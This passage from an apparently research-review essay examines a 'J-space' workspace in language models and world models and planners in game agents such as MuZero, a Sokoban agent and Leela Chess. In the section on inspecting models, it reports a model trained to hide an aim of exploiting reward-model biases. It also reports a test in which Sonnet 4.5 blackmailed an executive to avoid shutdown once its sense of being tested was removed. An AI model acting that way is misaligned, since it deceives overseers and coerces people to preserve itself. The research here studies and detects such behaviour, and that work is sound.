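The remainder contained most of the variance but had much less effect, and most of that effect passed through the J-space. This is strong evidence that the model uses the J-space in these tasks. It also shows why researchers should not search for an interface by activation size alone.

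The J-space can hold plans as well as facts. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" as the upcoming rhyme. Replacing it with "light" changed the end of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned ending had influenced the words leading up to it.

### One message and many readers

If the J-space is a shared channel, a single swap should affect many different calculations. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in the J-space during prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

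The swap's success rate varied widely by category. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that the lens does not find. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so researchers can partly predict when a swap will work. When swaps failed, the model usually still answered the original question correctly.

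The weights also suggest that many components read from the channel. Dense layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, but hardly amplified the directions written by single neurons. A small group of attention heads copied J-space content from one token to another. When the researchers switched off the top 1% of these heads, 67% of the lens's 25 highest-ranked words stayed in the top 25 in the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they switched off random heads. The model's predicted next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads, so the copying heads mainly affected the J-space rather than the immediate output.

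These results come closer to showing an interface than anything in the OPT study, because several calculations respond appropriately to the same message. However, they identify more components that read from the J-space than components that write to it. Neurons do write to the J-space, especially in its later layers, but Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out what causes a particular concept to enter it.

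### Information that takes another route

The same fact can reach one calculation through the J-space and another by a different route. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

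Line lengths gave a similar result. In one example, the model counted 46 characters in a line, and replacing the forties with the sixties changed its answer to 65. When it had to give only the first letter of the number, it answered S instead of F. But the swap did not change where the model broke lines when it continued the text. No numbers appeared in the J-space during that task, although the model must have used information about line length.

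An edit to the J-space can therefore reach too few receivers, and a researcher who checked the edit by asking the model about the line length would not notice. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that harmful behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had made that behaviour automatic enough.

They also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most extensive version, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions and on judging the sentiment of a text barely changed. Performance on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5, so the statement in Anthropic's plain-language summary that the J-space is not involved in recalling simple facts is too strong as a general rule.

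### How stable the meanings are

One J-lens vector for "France" works in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, which is good evidence of a stable meaning. But the lens averages effects across contexts, and this helps to produce the result. If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it. The lens therefore selects messages with stable effects and cannot show what share of the network's messages they make up.

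The effect of a message can also change with depth. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a sentence that implied France without naming it, then asked it to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector from the early part of the J-space's range hardly affected the model's answers when it was asked for the implied country, but when it was asked for a different one, it named France about five times as often. Removing the vector from the later part made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. The early message seems to help the model avoid the word, while the later one is closer to an instruction to say it.

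Formats can vary with context too. Gurnee and colleagues cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that a model can represent facts about a person in different formats depending on whether the text is currently discussing that person or mentioned them earlier. When directly asked about those facts, the model could use only the format for the current person. A researcher who learned to read only that format would miss facts represented in the other.

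Ruthenis also expected messages to have parts that combine by fixed rules. The lens gives a list of words without showing how they fit together. The words "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" could describe a red cube and a blue ball, or a blue cube and a red ball. The model may store these relations in a way the lens cannot detect, so the study does not show whether the J-space has a grammar. The basic lens also has vectors only for single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black", though an extension of the method can find some longer words.

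### Using the channel to inspect a model

Even an incomplete reading can be useful. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score outputs during training, and to hide this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the model's answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens did not show them in the trained model. This is the kind of result Ruthenis hoped for, but the researchers using the J-lens already knew which words to look for. An auditor who did not know the aim would have had to notice them among the other words on the list.

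Editing the channel revealed behaviour that ordinary testing had missed. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and could blackmail the executive who planned to shut it down. Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". The share of runs in which the model's written reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. This intervention is less precise than swapping two animals because it removed directions for a whole group of related words, and it is hard to rule out other effects on the model's reasoning.

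### What the J-space connects

The study is named after global workspace theory, the account of consciousness as pooled information that Ruthenis cited. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, written at Anthropic's invitation, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache found many similarities to their own version of the theory. They also pointed out that the J-space has no neurons of its own. Its directions share neurons with other directions, whereas they expect the brain's workspace to rely on specialised cells with long-range connections. Partitioning the neurons would therefore not isolate the J-space.

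In another invited response, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues question whether "broadcast" means the same thing in a system without clear modules. In the traditional theory, the workspace sends information to every module. A language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary in complexity and in how closely they are connected, and the J-space may never affect some of them. Gurnee and colleagues agree that they have not shown that the rest of the network consists of encapsulated modules.

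Most of the tests used Anthropic's models, whose weights are not public. The researchers released code for the lens. A response by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, includes a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article, includes an attempt to reproduce a small example on an open model.

Nobody has identified the modules on either side of the J-space, which matters more for Ruthenis's argument than for the usefulness of the lens. The J-space carries few messages at once, many parts of the network read them, and replacing one often has the expected effect. But when "spider" appears there, we don't know whether it came from a separate world model, or whether the part that uses it is a planner.

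## World models and planning in trained agents

Game-playing agents are useful for studying world models and planners because we know the rules of the game and can recognise a plan as a list of moves. Some of these agents are designed with a separate world model, while others are trained as a single network, and researchers have had to look for a world model inside it.

### Agents with a built-in world model

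The older study that Ruthenis held up as a precedent is *World Models*, by Ha and Schmidhuber (2018). Their agent drives a car round a randomly generated track, which it sees from above. One part of the agent compresses each video frame into a list of 32 numbers, z. Another part, a recurrent network, keeps a running memory h and predicts the next z from the current z, the memory and the agent's action. These two parts make up the world model. A third part, the controller, steers, accelerates and brakes according to the formula

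a = W [z h] + b

where [z h] is the two lists joined end to end.

The controller has 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the world model. It outputs three numbers, each with 289 parameters (288 weights and a constant). The world model therefore passes 288 numbers to the controller, 32 from z and 256 from h.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on 10,000 drives with random actions, without using the score. They then trained the controller to raise the score. So only the controller's 867 parameters depend on the goal, which is the separation of knowledge from goals that Ruthenis wanted.

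A controller that received only z scored 632 on average, and one that received both z and h scored 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Giving the first controller an extra layer instead of h raised its score only to 788, so the extra computation did not make up for the missing information from the memory.

However, this agent has no planner. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that it does not need to imagine possible futures as it drives, because h already contains information about what is likely to happen next. In Ruthenis's terms, the channel runs from a world model to something more like a shard than a planner.

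The division does make the channel easier to read. The part that produces z has a decoder that turns z back into a picture, so anyone can change one of the 32 numbers and see how the picture changes. In another game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside the world model's predictions and then transferred it to the real game. This gives some support to Ruthenis's idea of keeping a world model and training a new decision-maker on it, though only for a simple game.

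DeepMind's MuZero does plan. It encodes the current position as a list of numbers z. For any imagined action, its model then predicts the next z and the reward. From each z, it also predicts how good the position is and a probability π for each action, based on what the agent would usually do. A hand-written search explores sequences of imagined actions. At each point it tries the action with the highest value of

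Q + cπ√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the action so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries of all actions from that point, and c is about 1.25.

The search uses only rewards, position values and action probabilities, so researchers know exactly where the interface is and what each message means. But the messages don't include where the ball is or why a position is bad. Work on value equivalence suggests that a planner can do without this information.

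The MuZero paper, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), also gives a reason to avoid Ha and Schmidhuber's approach of training the parts separately. If the model is trained separately, the agent cannot adapt it for planning, and the model's errors may compound as the planner looks further ahead. MuZero therefore trains its networks together. Developers who want a world model that is independent of any goal may have to accept worse planning.

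### Whether MuZero's model supports new plans

If a world model is a general store of knowledge, a planner should be able to use it to judge plans that the agent has never tried. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on agents trained to balance a pole, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout. It compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

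The predictions were very accurate a few steps ahead but less accurate further ahead, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were also worse for action sequences the agent was unlikely to take. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models saved early in training were inaccurate when used to evaluate the better strategies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model could search for longer and still not recognise a better strategy.

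He and colleagues then let the search explore freely by giving every action the same probability π. They also replaced the position values with the results of random play inside the model, so that the outcome depended more on the model. Free search failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but far less well than free search with the environment's true rules. When they restored the usual probabilities, planning in the pole and spacecraft tasks did better than following those probabilities without search, but planning in Breakout did not.

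The search formula helps to explain this. Suppose the search has made 100 tries and all actions have the same Q. An action with a π of 0.5 that the search has tried 49 times gets a bonus of 1.25 × 0.5 × 10 / 50 = 0.125, the same as an untried action with a π of 0.01. The probabilities therefore keep the search close to familiar behaviour, where the model is more accurate.

The test was demanding because random play in the spacecraft task could last 128 steps, while training had unrolled the model for only 10. Even so, it suggests that knowing the interface is not enough to retarget a search. Plans for a new goal may require unfamiliar actions, and z may leave out facts that did not matter for the old goal.

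Tools for studying built-in world models have usually worked with only one design. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, describe software that uses the same commands for several designs. Each model must provide four functions, which encode an observation, move the state forward, set the starting state, and draw a sample. Researchers can then change an activation, replay the episode, and see how the predicted future changes.

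Researchers still have to decode each model separately because the shared commands do not give the models a common internal format. So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, which takes no actions and so has no planner.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a network design that plays the game well. Its training is model-free, which means it rewards good play without requiring the network to predict what will happen next. The network has three layers and runs each of them three times before every move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations corresponding to the squares of the level.

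In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe's output was up, down, left, right or never, and its only input was the 32 activations for that square in one layer.

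These probes did far better than probes that were given the level itself, which suggests that the network had computed the answers. Adding the activations of the eight surrounding squares hardly helped, so the plan for a square seems to be stored at that square. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

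To change a plan, Bush and colleagues added a probe's vector w for the answer they wanted to the activations g at a square:

g′ = g + w

They designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates, with the results for random vectors of similar size in brackets.

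| Layer edited | Changing the agent's route | Changing a box's route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, perhaps because almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short route. This makes the result for box routes in the first layer fairly weak evidence that the agent uses the plan, but the other results are good evidence. The edits specified only the start of the long route, and in the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the agent's decoded plan then changed to follow the rest of that route.

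### How the Sokoban agent builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read another DRC agent's plan without probes. They inspected all 96 of the agent's channels. In 59, which they call path channels, a high activation at a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction, or in one of several. Another eight channels mainly mark the locations of targets, boxes and the agent. Eight more represent the next action, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21.

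Some path channels hold moves that the agent will make soon, and others hold later ones. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The second push stays in a long-term channel until the first is finished, then moves to a short-term one.

The network extends its plan with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. Let p(x) be the activation at square x of the channel for pushing a box to the right. In simplified form, one kernel does this:

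p(x + 1) ← p(x + 1) + k·p(x)

where k is a positive weight. A box pushed right from square 3 lands on square 4, so the kernel marks square 4 as the next place to push right. Another kernel works backward from the target. Walls produce negative activations, which the same kernels carry back along the path. This erases the last few steps and lets a different route emerge. When two routes compete, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another until only the strongest is left.

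Taufeeque and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the mechanism. When they made the activations at certain walls positive, the agent planned a route through a wall. When they cut the links between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. Multiplying the kernels by 1.4 let the agent, trained only on 10 × 10 levels, solve a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same kinds of kernels in four other networks they had trained independently.

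### Whether the map, plan and search are separate

The plan is the easiest part of the Sokoban agent to separate from the rest. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by only 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

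This is weaker evidence about the map, because the agent sees the whole level at every step and can immediately work out again where the boxes are. Erasing a stored map would therefore do little harm, even if the agent depended on having one.

The agent's search and its knowledge of how boxes move share the same weights. The weight that carries activation from square 3 to square 4 represents the fact that a push moves a box one square, and the search also uses it to extend a plan. To make the agent expect pushes to move boxes two squares, researchers would have to change the search.

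The preference for short routes is not held in a separate part of the network either. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step in training, but the activations in the path channels do not reflect the length of a path. The agent tends to take short routes because they take less time to grow, so they usually connect a box to a target first. Researchers who wanted to remove this preference would therefore not find it in an input to the search.

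Further on, the agent has a clear interface between the plan and the action. Four channels, one for each direction, pick out the next move at the agent's square. Another four copy it across the grid, where the output layers use it. Setting these channels to a different action made the agent take that action 98.9% of the time for the first four and 99.7% for the second four. The messages have fixed meanings and editing them has predictable effects, as Ruthenis expected of an interface. But these channels carry only the next move, so reading them gives little warning of what the agent will do later.

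Edits to the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. A probe that predicts behaviour well may therefore be a poor guide to what to edit.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

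Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network that proposes moves, without the search. This network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It receives one position and chooses a move in a single pass.

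The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not. In one, White offers a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network computes the checkmate before choosing the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect that choice, even though the knight move does not involve that square.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position that strongly affected Leela's choice of move. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the network as it processed the original. In layer 10, doing this for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the destination of the first move,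 the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

One attention head often carried information from the destination of the third move back to the destination of the first. Setting this connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

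As in Sokoban, the chess network's knowledge of the rules seems to be part of its look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues found that 78 of its 360 attention heads link squares the way knights, bishops or rooks move. In puzzles with more than three moves, they took the heads for the piece that made the third move and blocked most of the information those heads carried from the square it moved to. This lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. These heads probably also have simpler uses that do not involve looking ahead, so they belong neither to a separate planner nor to a separate store of rules.

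Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that favoured look-ahead and followed only one line of play in each. They did not test whether the network compares several lines, which is what people usually mean by search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) found that the same network looks as far ahead as the seventh move and can consider more than one branch, but the effects depended heavily on puzzle type, and a probe for the seventh move was not very accurate.

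### When the network does not follow its plan

Leela sometimes ranks the correct move highest in an earlier layer but then plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, used a version of the logit lens to see which move the network ranked highest after each layer, and found 8,648 puzzles where this happened. Nearly half of the puzzles ended in checkmate.

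The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The activations for future moves still mattered, and a probe could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. But most of the correct lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move was ahead until the last feed-forward layer.

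Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a general preference for safe play was overriding the look-ahead. They changed the activations late in the network so that it gave less weight to threats from the opponent, and it then solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On 10,000 separate, ordinary puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes helped much less. They do not know exactly how the network implements this preference, but the result is good evidence that the preference is one cause of the mistakes.

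The training objective does not seem to be the cause. Leela's usual training search, run on these positions, gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so training on such positions would have rewarded that move. The network probably learned a heuristic that works in most games and applied it to positions where it fails.

This matters for Ruthenis's hope of reading a system's plans directly. A researcher who read only the look-ahead in one of these puzzles would expect a sacrifice, but Leela would play a quiet move. Ruthenis expected learned habits to compete with one another and shape plans. In Leela, a habit can also override the result of the look-ahead, so researchers would have to read the later layers too.

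### Planning inside language models

Leela receives the board as its input, whereas a network that receives only a list of moves has to infer the position. Jenner and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which networks trained on lists of moves learned to track the board in Othello and chess. A representation of the board is one part of a world model, but finding one does not show that the network uses it to plan.

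A network may perform well without a general method. Sandmann and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nikankin and colleagues, which found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general algorithm. Good performance in a game or a language task is therefore weak evidence of a world model or a planner.

Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of planning in language models because the end of a line limits what can come before it, as in the J-space experiment with "fight" and "light". Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already traced a range of computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that that study's explanations hold only for the prompts it examined, whereas an explanation based on a network's weights applies to every input. Researchers would need an explanation based on weights, or tests on many prompts, to establish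 that a channel has a fixed format.

A model writing a couplet could store information about the coming rhyme at the last word of the first line or at the line break that follows. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found such information at the line break in many models. But nearly all of them, including every Qwen3 model up to 32 billion parameters and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion, relied on the last word instead. They may have just attended to that word when generating the rhyme, which requires no plan. A researcher who used only a probe could mistake the unused information at the line break for a plan.

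The choice between "a" and "an" is another useful test of planning because it depends on the next word. A model that is about to write "owl" has to write "an" first. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) strengthened features that represented a planned word. The models often went on to write that word, but they less often put the right article before it. A plan should control both the word and the steps leading to it, but these features had less control over the steps.

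In the same study, the smallest models had few planning features. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the number of active planning features differed greatly between correct and incorrect answers. The largest model had relatively many whether its answer was correct or incorrect. Its mistakes may resemble Leela's, in which a plan is present but does not determine the output, though counting features is not enough to establish this.

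Testing for longer plans is harder because a powerful probe might itself compute part of the plan. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem in a language-model agent that has to navigate to a goal. Its decoder predicts every step of the route at once. A decoder that predicted one step at a time could predict that an agent moving right would keep moving right, even if the activations contained little information about the rest of the route.

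### How the systems compare

The table compares the two designs that have a built-in world model with the three kinds of network trained as one piece.

| System | World model found? | Planner found? | Boundary between them found? | Does an edit there work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber's driver | Yes, built in | No, the controller only reacts | Yes, a channel of 288 numbers | No edit reported, but a controller without h scored 632 instead of 906 |
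| MuZero | Yes, built in, but less accurate for unfamiliar actions | Yes, a hand-written search | Yes: rewards, position values and action probabilities | With equal probabilities and no value network, search failed in two of three tasks |
| Sokoban agent | In part: locations of objects and how they move | Yes, a search from both ends | No, the same kernels do both jobs | Not applicable; edits to the plan itself usually work |
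| Leela's network | In part: how pieces move | In part: look-ahead | No | Not applicable; disrupting future-move squares makes the correct move less likely |
| Language models | In part: facts and concepts that affect answers | In part: some planned words | No | Not applicable; edits to planned words often work |

The game-playing networks without a built-in world model are an imperfect test of Ruthenis's claim. Both the Sokoban agent and Leela receive the whole position before every move, so they have little need to store facts about the world in one place for later use. Each also plays only one game, whereas his argument assumes a system that has to use the same facts in many activities. A better test would hide most of a Sokoban level and give the agent several kinds of task in it. The agent would have to remember where the boxes were, and researchers could check whether changing one remembered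 location altered its plans in every task.
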